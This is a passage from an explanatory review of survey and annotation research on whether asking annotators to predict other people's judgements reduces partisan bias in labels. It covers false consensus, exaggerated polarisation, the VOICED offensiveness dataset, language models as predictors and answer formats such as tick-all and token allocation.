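
Dividing the gaps gives a w of 0.30 for the Democratic-stance arguments and 0.25 for the Republican-stance ones, so roughly 0.3. This is a calculation from the published averages and not a result that Jakobsen and colleagues report. It is also imprecise, because the averages are rounded to two decimals. The statistical models that the researchers fitted to individual answers put both prediction gaps at 0.02, which would make w about 0.2. (Their table lists the judgement gap on Democratic-stance arguments as 0.01, but this looks like a misprint, since the test statistic next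 to it implies about 0.10.)

With w at 0.3, the shared guess is 0.53 for the Democratic-stance arguments and 0.49 for the Republican-stance ones, while the true averages were 0.67 and 0.50. Apart from their own reading, annotators seem to have had little idea that people would rate the Democratic-stance arguments more highly. This also explains why Republicans, to the researchers' surprise, rated those arguments at 0.62 on average but predicted that others would rate them lower. The shared guess of 0.53 pulled their predictions down.

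The model's weak point is its assumption that both parties start from the same guess, which cannot be confirmed from party averages. At most, w can equal the standard deviation of people's predictions divided by the standard deviation of their own judgements, a ratio between 0.43 and 0.54 depending on the party and the kind of argument. Anyone with the open data could estimate w directly by measuring, within each party, how much people's predictions rise with their own judgements.

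A w of 0.3 fits the results of Experiment 2 less well. On the Democratic-stance arguments, Democrats' average judgement was 0.07 above Republicans', but their average prediction was 0.02 below Republicans'. Perhaps people rely less on their own reading when they have to think about each party in turn. The groups were small, though, and the difference in predictions was not statistically significant.

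### False consensus

A positive w is a sign of false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own answer. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, named this tendency and defined it more carefully. They predicted that people who chose an option would think it more common than people who rejected it would.

In their first study, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket tells the reader that a crew has filmed them praising the shop, and asks them to sign a release so that the film can be used in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, and later said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated that 76% of their peers would, while those who would refuse estimated 57%. Averaged over the four stories, students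 who chose an option estimated that 66% of their peers would choose it, while the other students estimated 49%.

The comparison between the two groups matters because people do not always overestimate support for their own choice. In a story about coursework, 80% of the students preferred to write a paper alone rather than in a group, but they estimated that only 67% of their peers would do the same. The 20% who preferred a group paper estimated that 54% of their peers would too.

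In the model, if choosing an option counts as 1 and rejecting it as 0, a difference of 17 percentage points between the groups is a w of 0.17. For individual stories, w ranges from 0.09 to about 0.21. The estimate from the party experiments is a little higher, but those experiments used a very different task.

The students' answers also help show whether people project their own judgement only because they have just had to state it, which the party experiments left open. In the first study, the students estimated others' choices before stating their own. In a second study, 80 students described themselves on 34 usable items and estimated how other students would answer. Half described themselves first, and half estimated first. The order made no relevant difference. On 32 of the items, students who gave one answer thought it was more common than students who gave the opposite answer did.

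Ross and colleagues called the effect a bias, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that projecting can be rational. Someone who knows nothing about a population except their own answer has a sample of one. If every share from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, answering "yes" should raise their estimate of the share who would say "yes" from 50% to 67%, and answering "no" should lower it to 33%. That difference of 33 points is about twice what the Stanford students showed. Projection becomes a mistake when people have better evidence and ignore it. After someone has seen 20 other people's answers, their estimate should differ by only about 4 points depending on whether their own answer is "yes" or "no".

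The same reasoning applies to ratings. Suppose individual readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 around a text's average. If the averages of different texts have a standard deviation of 0.2, an annotator who knows only their own rating and the typical text's average predicts best by giving their own rating a weight, w, of about 0.3. If the texts are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best w is 0.1. A w of 0.3 could therefore be sensible for an annotator who has never seen anyone else's ratings.

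Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, found strong projection in judgements about the meaning of words, which are closer to annotation than decisions about commercials are. They asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch, and had them guess how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer. Participants expected about two thirds to agree, almost regardless of whether the true figure was close to 0% or 80%. Dawes's calculation gives exactly two thirds for someone who knows only their own answer. But participants expected more agreement on the questions where nearly everyone agreed, so they had some awareness of other people's views.

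False consensus also tends to be larger on questions that leave more room for interpretation, according to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). This is a problem for partisan labelling because the parties also differ most when texts or instructions are vague. The gap in predictions is the gap in own judgements multiplied by w, and both could be larger for a vague text.

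### Exaggerated polarisation

People also think the parties are further apart than they are. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* describes a survey of 510 randomly selected Americans by the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 on average and Republicans at about 4.5, a gap of 1.1 points. Respondents placed the typical Democrat at 2.9 and the typical Republican at 5.1, a gap twice as large. They mostly misjudged the other party. Democrats put Republicans nearly a point too far to the right but were almost correct about fellow Democrats, and Republicans made a similar mistake about Democrats.

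This is a long-standing tendency. *Perceived Political Polarization* (2015) found it consistently in over thirty years of data from the American National Election Study.

People also exaggerate how many party supporters fit their party's stereotypes. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party. On average, respondents thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were, and that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People overestimated these shares for their own party too, but by less. Democrats overestimated the stereotypically Democratic groups by 214%, while Republicans overestimated them by 306%. People who followed political news most closely generally made the largest errors.

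Ahler and Sood also checked whether respondents believed their answers. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference, so they probably weren't exaggerating just to insult the other side. Telling them each group's share of the American population didn't make their answers more accurate either.

However, the size of the exaggeration depends on how the question is asked. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes* (Dias, Lelkes and Pearl, 2024), people placed tokens on an 11-point scale to show where they thought 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans stood on abortion, border control or gun control. In a demographically representative sample, the averages of these tokens were not consistently too extreme. In an online experiment, participants who placed tokens put the parties 4.8 to 5.2 points apart, while those who gave a single position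 for each party put them 5.7 to 6.4 points apart. The true distance was 3.0 to 3.7 points. People tended to place extreme tokens first, so Dias, Lelkes and Pearl suspect a quick single answer reflects the extremists who come to mind most easily. In the party experiments, annotators gave a range for each average without having to think about individual people, so they may well have been prone to the larger exaggeration.

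All these surveys covered policy positions or social groups. An annotator who exaggerates Republicans' opposition to the minimum wage will probably also underestimate how many Republicans would label a sentence in favour of it as an argument, but the surveys didn't test this.

### How the errors change a label

False consensus keeps the partisan gap open, since each party's predictions stay partly attached to its own judgements. It needn't make the final label worse. On a panel that is half Democrats and half Republicans, the pull towards the two parties' own judgements is, on average, a pull towards the population's true average. In the model, the systematic error of such a panel is

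systematic error = (1 − w)·(s − true average)

so a larger w makes the average prediction more accurate. On a panel from one party, false consensus pulls the label towards that party's reading.

An annotator who predicts the average of both parties has to combine a guess about each, so exaggerating the gap between the parties doesn't necessarily distort the prediction. Suppose Democrats would rate a Republican-stance argument 0.44 and Republicans would rate it 0.56. An annotator who guesses 0.34 and 0.66 still arrives at the correct average of 0.50.

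The errors don't cancel if annotators exaggerate only one party's reaction. For example, Democrats might rate a Democratic-stance argument 0.72 and Republicans 0.62. If an annotator is right about the Democrats but guesses 0.42 for the Republicans, the combined prediction is 0.57 instead of 0.67. These guesses are invented, but Jakobsen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Experiment 2. For the Republican-stance arguments, participants exaggerated both parties' reactions in opposite directions, and their combined predictions were about right. For the Democratic-stance arguments, they exaggerated only the Republicans' reaction, and their combined predictions were too low.

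Exaggeration can also hide false consensus. Suppose annotators are right about their own party but overestimate the other party's distance from it by 0.10. For the same Democratic-stance argument, Democrats would estimate the Republican rating at 0.52 and predict an average of 0.62, while Republicans would estimate the Democratic rating at 0.82 and predict 0.72. Republicans would then predict the higher rating despite giving the lower one themselves. If both groups also gave their own judgement a weight of 0.5, the gap in predictions would disappear. The two errors can therefore offset each other and leave a small gap, so the true w in Experiment 1 could be somewhat above 0.3.

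### Answering near the middle of the scale

Perhaps the participants simply answered close to 0.5 when they weren't sure. People often do something similar when they estimate percentages. The polling company YouGov explains that people who are unsure how large a group is tend to shift their estimate towards 50%, so they overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate that of large ones.

This habit probably accounts for some of the errors that Ahler and Sood found, since the true figures of 6% and 2% are far below 50%, but it can't account for all of them. When respondents had to divide each party into groups that added up to 100%, they thought 19% of Republicans earned under $50,000, compared with 41% in reality, and that 16% were aged 18 to 39, compared with 33%. Both estimates were further from 50% than the true figure, in the direction of the stereotype. Kardosh and Sklar (2026),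 in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, make a similar point with experiments in which 45% of the faces people saw were Black. Participants estimated that more than half were, which a pull towards 50% can't explain. Kardosh and Sklar think that uncertainty and the way minorities stand out probably both contribute.

Jakobsen and colleagues reject this explanation because the separate predictions for the two parties diverged in Experiment 2, showing that participants had a view about which party would rate an argument more highly. But a team would use the midpoint of the two predictions as the label, and the midpoint of opposed predictions is close to 0.5 whether or not they are accurate. Someone who predicts 0.70 for one party and 0.42 for the other produces a label of 0.56, and would produce the same label for any text that evoked the same stereotypes.

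The combined predictions in Experiment 2 were close together. The middle half lay between 0.50 and 0.62 for the Democratic-stance arguments and between about 0.46 and 0.56 for the Republican-stance ones. By contrast, the middle half of Republicans' own judgements of the Republican-stance arguments ranged from 0.25 to 0.89.

The answer format may have added to the bunching. Participants gave a lower and an upper bound for the average, and the researchers took the midpoint. Someone who thinks the average is about 0.8, but is unsure and wants a range 0.6 wide, can go no higher than 0.4 to 1.0, which has a midpoint of 0.7.

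### Separating correction from compression

If predictions only corrected for partisanship, the gap between the parties would shrink while the gap between highly rated and poorly rated texts stayed the same. If predictions only compressed the scale, both gaps would shrink by the same proportion. The figures below, all calculated from Experiment 1's published table of averages and standard deviations, provide a rough check of these two explanations.

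| | Own judgements | Predictions | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap, Democratic-stance arguments | 0.10 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Partisan gap, Republican-stance arguments | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Partisan gap in standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Difference between the two kinds of argument | 0.17 | 0.08 | 47% |

The third row divides each gap by the typical spread of answers within a party, and the results are nearly the same for both kinds of argument. If participants had only moved their own judgements towards the middle by the same proportion, the gap and the spread would have shrunk together and this ratio would have stayed at 0.36. It fell to about 0.20, so they did something more. This doesn't prove that they corrected for partisan bias, because random guessing also lowers the ratio by adding spread without adding a partisan gap. With a w of 0.3, half or more of the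 variance in the predictions comes from something other than people's own judgements, and some of that is surely guesswork.

The last row is more informative because guesswork averages out over hundreds of people. Across both parties, participants rated the Democratic-stance arguments 0.67 on average and the Republican-stance ones 0.50. Their predictions averaged about 0.58 and 0.50, showing less than half of the real difference between the texts.

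Compression on that scale would have cut the partisan gaps from 0.10 and 0.12 to about 0.05 and 0.06 without any correction. The gaps actually fell to 0.03. By this estimate, compression accounts for roughly three quarters of the reduction and correction for the rest. If a team stretched the predictions until the two kinds of argument were 0.17 apart again, the partisan gap would grow back to about 0.06. This would still be a worthwhile improvement, around 40% smaller than the gap in annotators' own judgements, but well short of the 70 to 75% reduction in the raw numbers.

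This split is only approximate. If the prediction gaps were 0.02, as in the researchers' statistical models, compression's share would fall to about two thirds. The difference between the kinds of argument also comes from only two texts of each kind. Compression is even stronger in Experiment 2, where that difference falls from 0.16 to about 0.06, but the partisan gaps there are too uncertain to split in the same way.

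Careful annotators can produce compressed predictions, because someone who is unsure how others will rate a text should stay fairly close to what is typical. But when a team averages a thousand such predictions, the average stays too close to the shared guess, because everyone has been cautious in the same direction.

How much harm this does depends on the text. On the Democratic-stance arguments, even a large all-Democrat panel would get closer to the true average with its members' own judgements than with their predictions. On the Republican-stance arguments, the same panel would miss the true average by 0.06 with own judgements but by only 0.02 with predictions, because cautious guesses end up near 0.50, which is the true average for these arguments.

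## Choosing whose judgements annotators should predict

A team that asks for predictions has to tell its annotators whose judgements to predict. Jakobsen and colleagues described a population of half Democrats and half Republicans in one experiment and asked about each party separately in the other. A team could also ask about "most people" without saying who they are, or ask annotators only about the party they don't belong to.

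| Annotators predict | What the team must know beforehand | Who has tried it with Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| "Most people" | Nothing about politics | Apparently nobody |
| A population with stated party shares | That party affects the labels, and which shares it wants | Jakobsen and colleagues, Experiment 1 |
| Each party separately | That party affects the labels (it can choose the shares later) | Jakobsen and colleagues, Experiment 2 |
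| Only the other party | That party affects the labels, and which party each annotator belongs to | Weerasooriya and colleagues |

### Comparing the options

"Most people" is the easiest option, but Democrats and Republicans may imagine different groups. Suppose Democrats would rate a sentence 0.72 on average and Republicans 0.62, and every annotator knows this. If Democrats imagine a group that is 70% Democratic, they will predict 0.69. If Republicans imagine one that is 70% Republican, they will predict 0.65. The vague wording alone would create a partisan gap of 0.04. The team also couldn't measure the predictions' systematic error, because it never specified whose average they should match. Jakobsen and colleagues left open whether a broad description, such as "a representative group", would work as well as one that mentions party.

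Stating the party shares gives every annotator the same target. The exact shares matter fairly little, since moving 10% of the population from one party to the other shifts the true average by a tenth of the partisan gap, or about 0.01 for the argument texts. Leaving out Independents could matter more, because they are part of the American public and don't always fall between the two parties. A good description of the population gives the country, the share of each political group and the instructions these people have read. Jakobsen and colleagues told participants that the others had received the same instructions. Without that detail, annotators might predict how people would react to the text in everyday life.

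Asking about each party separately lets a team choose each party's share afterwards, or change it for a new project, but it doubles the number of predictions. Separate questions did not make the predictions more accurate in the party experiments. For the Democratic-stance arguments, the midpoint of the two predictions was 0.12 to 0.13 too low on average, compared with about 0.10 for the single prediction. The midpoints varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.12 instead of 0.14 to 0.16, which would help a small panel. These figures come from two separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

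The last option is attractive to a team that can't recruit enough people from one party. For example, a team with only Democratic annotators can get a balanced label by using their own judgements to represent Democrats and their predictions to represent Republicans. But this option relies on predictions about the other party, which are less accurate than people's predictions about their own.

A population with stated shares seems the best default. It has the largest experiment behind it and needs only one prediction per text.

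### Finding the trait behind the disagreement

All the options except "most people" assume that the team already knows that party divides its annotators. Jakobsen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which may reduce a documented bias but is not suited to one that nobody has thought to look for. They also point out that media habits and opinions may matter more than demographic traits in some tasks.

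Suppose older and younger people disagree about whether a comment is offensive, while Democrats and Republicans agree. If the question describes a population of half Democrats and half Republicans, annotators may imagine a partisan difference that doesn't exist. Because the question doesn't mention age, a mostly young panel may also overlook how older people read the comment and still produce the label young people would give.

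An apparent effect of party can also partly reflect other traits. In Luo and colleagues' study of labels for statements about global warming, Democrats leaned the opposite way from Republicans, but the Democrats' effect weakened once the model included other characteristics. A pilot should therefore record age, gender, race and education as well as politics, and the statistical model should include them together. If a team tests eight traits, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level by luck is about one in three, so the team should confirm a surprising result with new annotators before building a question around it.

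Sometimes no demographic trait explains much of the disagreement between annotators. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets in which many people had labelled the same texts for offensiveness. No single demographic trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in the labels given to a text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Most of the disagreement was between individuals, and describing the population by its demographic groups won't tell annotators much about those individual differences.

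### How well people predict other political groups

Weerasooriya and colleagues tested whether annotators can predict what people with different politics will find offensive. Their dataset, VOICED, contains 2,310 comments posted between 2014 and 2022 on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 are general comments, 600 contain the word "gun" and 600 contain "abortion". To select the comments, the researchers ran nine automatic offence classifiers and sampled from three groups: comments that nearly all the classifiers flagged, comments that hardly any flagged, and comments on which they split about evenly. VOICED therefore has a much larger share of borderline comments than an ordinary comment section.

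About 20 workers on Mechanical Turk labelled each comment. After their pilot drew mostly Democrats, the researchers reserved at least six places per comment for each of the three political groups. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. Each annotator said how offensive they found the comment and predicted how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it.

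The researchers took the majority verdict, "offensive" or "not offensive", from each group's answers and, separately, from its predictions. They compared these verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Labels compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own labels: Democrats and Republicans | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
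| Own labels: Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Own labels: Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' own labels and Democrats' predictions of them | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' own labels and Independents' predictions of them | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Democrats' own labels and Republicans' predictions of them | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' own labels and Independents' predictions of them | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
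| Independents' own labels and Republicans' predictions of them | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Independents' own labels and Democrats' predictions of them | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Democrats' and Independents' predictions of Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Independents' and Republicans' predictions of Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Republicans' and Democrats' predictions of Independents | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

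On the general comments, Republicans' judgements were the hardest to predict. The other groups' predictions of them scored 0.37 and 0.35, while predictions of Democrats scored 0.38 and 0.46. Republicans were also the worst predictors, worse than Independents at predicting Democrats and worse than Democrats at predicting Independents.

These differences are small. With 1,110 comments, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is probably real, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.35 could easily be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans predicted each other about equally well, at 0.37 and 0.38. Republicans therefore look like poor predictors only when compared with Independents, who have more in common with Democrats.

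For a labelling team, the more important comparison in the table is between annotators' predictions of another group's labels and their own labels, which the team could use instead. Democrats' own labels agreed with Republicans' labels at 0.34, and their predictions agreed at 0.37. Independents' own labels matched Republicans' labels better (0.39) than their predictions did (0.35). Across all six pairings on the general comments, own labels and predictions both averaged 0.39, so asking people to predict another group's reaction made almost no difference, on average, to how well their labels matched that group's.

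This is consistent with the finding that predictions shrink the partisan gap. Kappa measures whether two groups pick out the same comments as offensive, and predictions can bring the parties' averages closer together without improving that agreement.

### Agreement among predictors is not accuracy

On the general comments, Democrats' and Independents' predictions of what would offend Republicans agreed with each other more than any other two sets of labels did, with a kappa of 0.49. Their agreement with Republicans' actual labels was only 0.37 and 0.35, respectively. Weerasooriya and colleagues warn that a pool of Democratic and Independent moderators would judge what offends Republicans fairly consistently but would still often be wrong.

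The abortion comments are a more extreme example. Independents' and Republicans' predictions of what Democrats would find offensive agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57, the highest in the table. Their agreement with Democrats' actual labels was 0.00 and −0.05, no better than guessing. Many teams treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, and a team that did so here would have rated its worst labels highest. The most likely explanation is that both groups had the same stereotype of a Democrat.

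The gun comments are harder to interpret because hardly any two sets of labels agreed, including the groups' own labels. Democrats and Independents agreed moderately on general comments but showed no agreement on these, and politics alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels are the same, and a majority of six or seven people is a noisy measure of a group's view. The gun comments are therefore weak evidence that people can't predict each other's judgements about guns.

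A team should check its annotators' predictions against judgements collected from members of the group they are predicting. A few dozen texts are enough to reveal a large systematic error if enough members of that group label each one.

### Relying on Independents

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used VOICED to study which group a team should trust to predict the other groups' judgements, in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. If one group predicts the others well, a team can hire more annotators from that group and fewer from the others.

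They measured cohesion, which is how closely people's labels match within a group or between two groups. Their main score for two groups, cross-replication reliability, compares individuals instead of majority verdicts. For each comment, it takes every pair made up of one Independent's prediction of Republicans and one Republican's own label, and records how often the two differ. The score is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

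so 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For people within one group, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which works in much the same way.

They also calculated other measures. Plurality size is the share of a group that chose its most popular label. Negentropy is higher when a group's answers are concentrated on one label, and cross negentropy applies a similar idea to two groups. Voting agreement compares two groups' most popular labels. The group association index divides agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. For annotators' own labels, it was 1.19 for Democrats, 1.17 for Independents and 0.90 for Republicans, who agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another.

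To judge whether a score was unusual, the researchers shuffled the annotators' political and demographic tags 1,000 times and recalculated it.

| Predictions compared with the group's own labels | Cross-replication reliability | Median after shuffling | Voting agreement | Median after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.163 | 0.137 | 0.354 | 0.212 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.127 | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.227 |
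| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.353 | 0.283 |
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.330 | 0.296 |

Independents predicted Republicans' judgements better than Democrats did, with a reliability of 0.163 against 0.127, and predicted Democrats' judgements better than Republicans did. Pandita and colleagues conclude that a team with a limited budget might hire slightly more Independents than members of either party. They also suggest including some Democrats, because the other groups represent Democrats' views poorly.

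Independents predicting Republicans scored 0.163 and Democrats scored 0.127, close to the alpha of 0.139 among Republicans' own labels. An Independent predicting Republicans therefore agreed with a typical Republican slightly more than two Republicans agreed with each other. A standard correction for disagreement within groups divides the score between the two groups by the square root of the product of their within-group scores. Independents' predictions had an alpha of 0.188, so their corrected score is 0.163 / √(0.188 × 0.139), or about 1.0. The corrected score for Democrats is about 0.8. These rough calculations from the published scores suggest that much of the apparent failure to understand Republicans comes from Republicans disagreeing among themselves.

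But the table combines all the comments, which makes the case for Independents look stronger than it is. On the general comments, Democrats predicted Republicans' judgements about as well as Independents did (0.37 and 0.35). Independents did better on abortion, where they scored 0.15 and Democrats scored −0.01. They also shared many of Republicans' own judgements on abortion, which may explain why they predicted them better. On another issue they might resemble Democrats more, so a team should test Independents on its own topic before hiring extra ones.

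Of the eight scores in the table, only the voting agreement of 0.354 was significant at the 5% level, and Pandita and colleagues did not correct for the large number of tests they ran. When they repeated the analysis of annotators' own labels without the annotators whose answers rarely matched anyone else's, seven results became significant and seven lost significance, about as many as chance alone would produce. They recommend using the p-values only to rank results by how likely each is to reflect a real difference.

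They also warn against relying on Independents when comments may contain dog whistles, coded insults that most people miss. If members of one marginal group aim such an insult at another group, the people who best predict the average reader's judgement may not notice it.

### Asking a language model instead

A language model could make the predictions instead of people. Weerasooriya and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Their prompt told the model that it was registered with one party and asked how offensive a comment would be to somebody registered with another. The model's answers matched the majority vote of the nine offence classifiers better than they matched the human labels.

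Another early test, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), examined how language models react to party names in a text. Four models, now several generations old, labelled 200 Austrian statements on immigration as positive, neutral or negative. Adding the Green Party's name made the models about 46 percentage points more likely to choose "positive", compared with 22 points for human coders in an earlier experiment. A different statistical model puts the effect on the language models at 14 points, so it is not clear that they reacted more strongly than people did. However, the names of centre-left and centre-right parties shifted the language models' labels but had no detectable effect on the human coders' labels.

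Most newer tests have used survey questions. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of Democrats' and Republicans' answers with real answers from the American National Election Studies. Most models got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size more than human predictors did.

Newer models have the same problem when they simulate individual respondents. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education and politics of real survey respondents and had them answer as those people. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and simulated members of each party answered too much alike. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model of the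 three, exaggerated the gap most. It answered all of a person's questions at once with little reasoning, which may have made it more likely to give answers typical of that person's party.

As with human predictors, this spoils a balanced label only if the model exaggerates one party's reaction more than the other's.

Asking a model for a group's whole distribution of answers usually works better than having it imitate individuals, according to *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026). This reverses the direction of the error, with models underestimating how much people with the same ideology agree, especially liberals. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) scored five models on how closely they matched Democrats' answers, with 100 as a perfect match. Claude 3.5 scored 90.5, and the five averaged 83.1.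 Adjusting the models' answers with human data raised the average to 86.3, mostly by improving the weakest model.

Text labels need a separate test, since a model could accurately predict Republicans' views on the minimum wage but not how they would label a sentence about it. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' study of offensiveness labels, which covered demographic traits rather than party. Nine models estimated what share of people would find a text offensive. When they also received an annotator's demographic profile and reasoned about how it might affect the reading, their estimates were off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 19 points without a profile. Based on how often annotators in these datasets agreed, that is roughly as accurate as averaging three or four randomly chosen people's own judgements. Asking the models directly for the share also gave better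 estimates than averaging their simulated individual labels.

However, the models overestimated agreement. Without demographic information, they predicted that 37% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people, when this was true of only 17%. Adding profiles and reasoning reduced the 37% to 26%. The human predictors in the toxicity data that Amin and colleagues used also underestimated how many people would object to a comment, so replacing them with a model won't necessarily remove the error.

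A model's predictions can also look more certain than they are. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive three age groups found a set of texts. When the model took on the role of people in each group, its estimates were off by more than 19 percentage points on average, and its confidence intervals contained the true figure only 13% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two methods that combined the model's labels with some human ones reduced the error to 4 and 6 points, and their intervals contained the true figure 95% of the time.

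A team could also train a model on a sample of texts that members of both parties have labelled. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), models trained to match the distribution of political opinions also matched it, imperfectly, on new questions in the same domain. It is unclear whether the same would happen with labels for new texts.

*Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had models including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini classify political tweets as offensive or not, as a person with a given nationality and political affiliation would.

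Repeating the 2023 test with a current model would cost little, because VOICED already has labels from real members of each party to compare such predictions with. The model should estimate the share of each party that would find a comment offensive, rather than answer as a party member. The researchers would have to average its errors over hundreds of comments, because a share measured from six of a party's annotators can easily be 20 percentage points off. VOICED has been public since 2023, so its labels may be in a current model's training data. Testing the model on a few hundred newly labelled comments would show whether that had inflated its score.

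## Wording the question, the answer format and the pay

After choosing a population, a team has to decide what annotators should report about it. Annotators could name the label that most people would choose, tick every label that some people would choose, rank the labels by popularity, estimate the share of people who would choose each label, or estimate the average rating. Some of these answers contain much more information than others, even if annotators make no mistakes.

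### Answers from perfect predictors

Suppose annotators choose between "argument" and "not an argument" for the minimum-wage sentence, and they all know that 60% of the population would choose "argument". The table shows what the team would get by pooling their answers for this sentence and for a clearer one that 90% of people would call an argument.

| Format | Sample question | Result if the truth is 60/40 | Result if the truth is 90/10 |
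|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | "Which answer would most of these people choose?" | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| All labels | "Tick every answer that some of these people would choose." | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Ranking | "Put the answers in order, starting with the most popular." | 56/44 | 56/44 |
| Share for each label | "Out of 100 of these people, how many would choose each answer?" | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| Average with a range | "If 'argument' counts as 1 and 'not an argument' as 0, between which two numbers does the average lie?" | A range around 0.60 | A range around 0.90 |

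(The team has to convert ticks and ranks into shares. Here the ticked labels split the weight equally, and the first and second ranks get weights of 5 and 4.)

If 60% of people would choose a label, annotators who all correctly name the majority label produce a 100/0 split, which is 40 percentage points off. Hiring more of them doesn't reduce the error, because they all give the same answer. Three randomly chosen people giving their own judgements would miss the 60% by 23 points on average, and ten people would miss it by 12.

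Asking annotators to predict the most common label is still sensible if that label is all the team needs. Perfect predictors would always get it right, whereas a majority vote among three people's own judgements would get it right only 65% of the time on this sentence.

With only two labels, ticking and ranking can't distinguish a narrow majority from a large one. The share is the best format for a yes-or-no task, provided annotators can estimate it reasonably well. On a graded scale, an average is quicker to give than a share for every step, but it doesn't show how people's answers are spread.

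### Eight formats tested on photographs of faces

Annotators aren't perfect predictors, and a more detailed question gives them more chances to make mistakes. Chung and colleagues measured how much this matters. They picked the 40 most ambiguous faces from a collection of 2,052 photographs of facial expressions and had 1,960 Mechanical Turk workers rate the emotion on a five-step scale from negative to positive. Each worker used one of eight formats. Workers picked one label, ticked all the plausible ones, ranked them or divided 100 tokens among them, and gave either their own answer or an estimate of what 100 other workers would choose. The researchers collected 30 answers per face in each format.

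The target was the distribution of 50 other workers' own labels for the same face, one from each worker. Chung and colleagues compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers that would have to move by how many steps they would move. Shifting a tenth of the answers by one step counts as 0.1, and shifting them from one end of the scale to the other counts as 0.4. The target was slightly uncertain, since resampling the 50 answers moved it by 0.11 on average.

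In the most efficient format, workers ticked all the labels they thought others would choose. Six people using this format came closer to the target than ten people who each picked one label of their own. This required 40% fewer workers but only 21.4% less working time, because each answer took about 31% longer. When workers ticked all the labels they found plausible themselves, eight were enough to get closer to the target than the ten, which saved 3.2% of the working time.

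Asking workers for the single label that most others would choose worked about as well as asking for their own label, with 10, 15 and 30 answers per face. This is a little surprising, because if all 30 workers had correctly named the majority label for an ambiguous face, their pooled answers would have been far from the true distribution. Many workers probably gave their own label again or guessed the majority wrongly.

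Asking workers to estimate others' answers instead of giving their own generally helped little. It improved single answers in the tick-all format and made a small difference across the formats with two answers per face, but the researchers found no significant effect with three or more. When they gave each format the working time of four ordinary labels, both tick-all formats beat the ordinary label, and it made no significant difference whether workers answered for themselves or for others. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from letting people choose more than one label. Chung and colleagues still advise asking workers to estimate others' answers, but their results support this mainly for projects with one or two annotators per item.

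The token format did worse than its detail would suggest. Workers using it picked and ordered the labels about as well as those using the ranking format, but they put too many of their tokens on a few labels. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which in their data ranged from 0 when all five labels had equal weight to 0.8 when one label had all of it. The average was 0.62, and it was nearly as high for the most ambiguous faces as for the clearer ones. Perhaps people become attached to the first emotion they see, but the experiment did not record the order in which they chose labels.

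The choice of faces probably favoured the tick-all format. Splitting the weight equally among several labels works well when people really disagree, and the format's advantage over a single label was larger for the more ambiguous faces. The advantage would be smaller in an ordinary dataset, where most items are fairly clear. The ranking formats had a different advantage, since the researchers converted the rankings into weights of 5, 4, 3 and so on, chosen because they gave better results than the alternatives.

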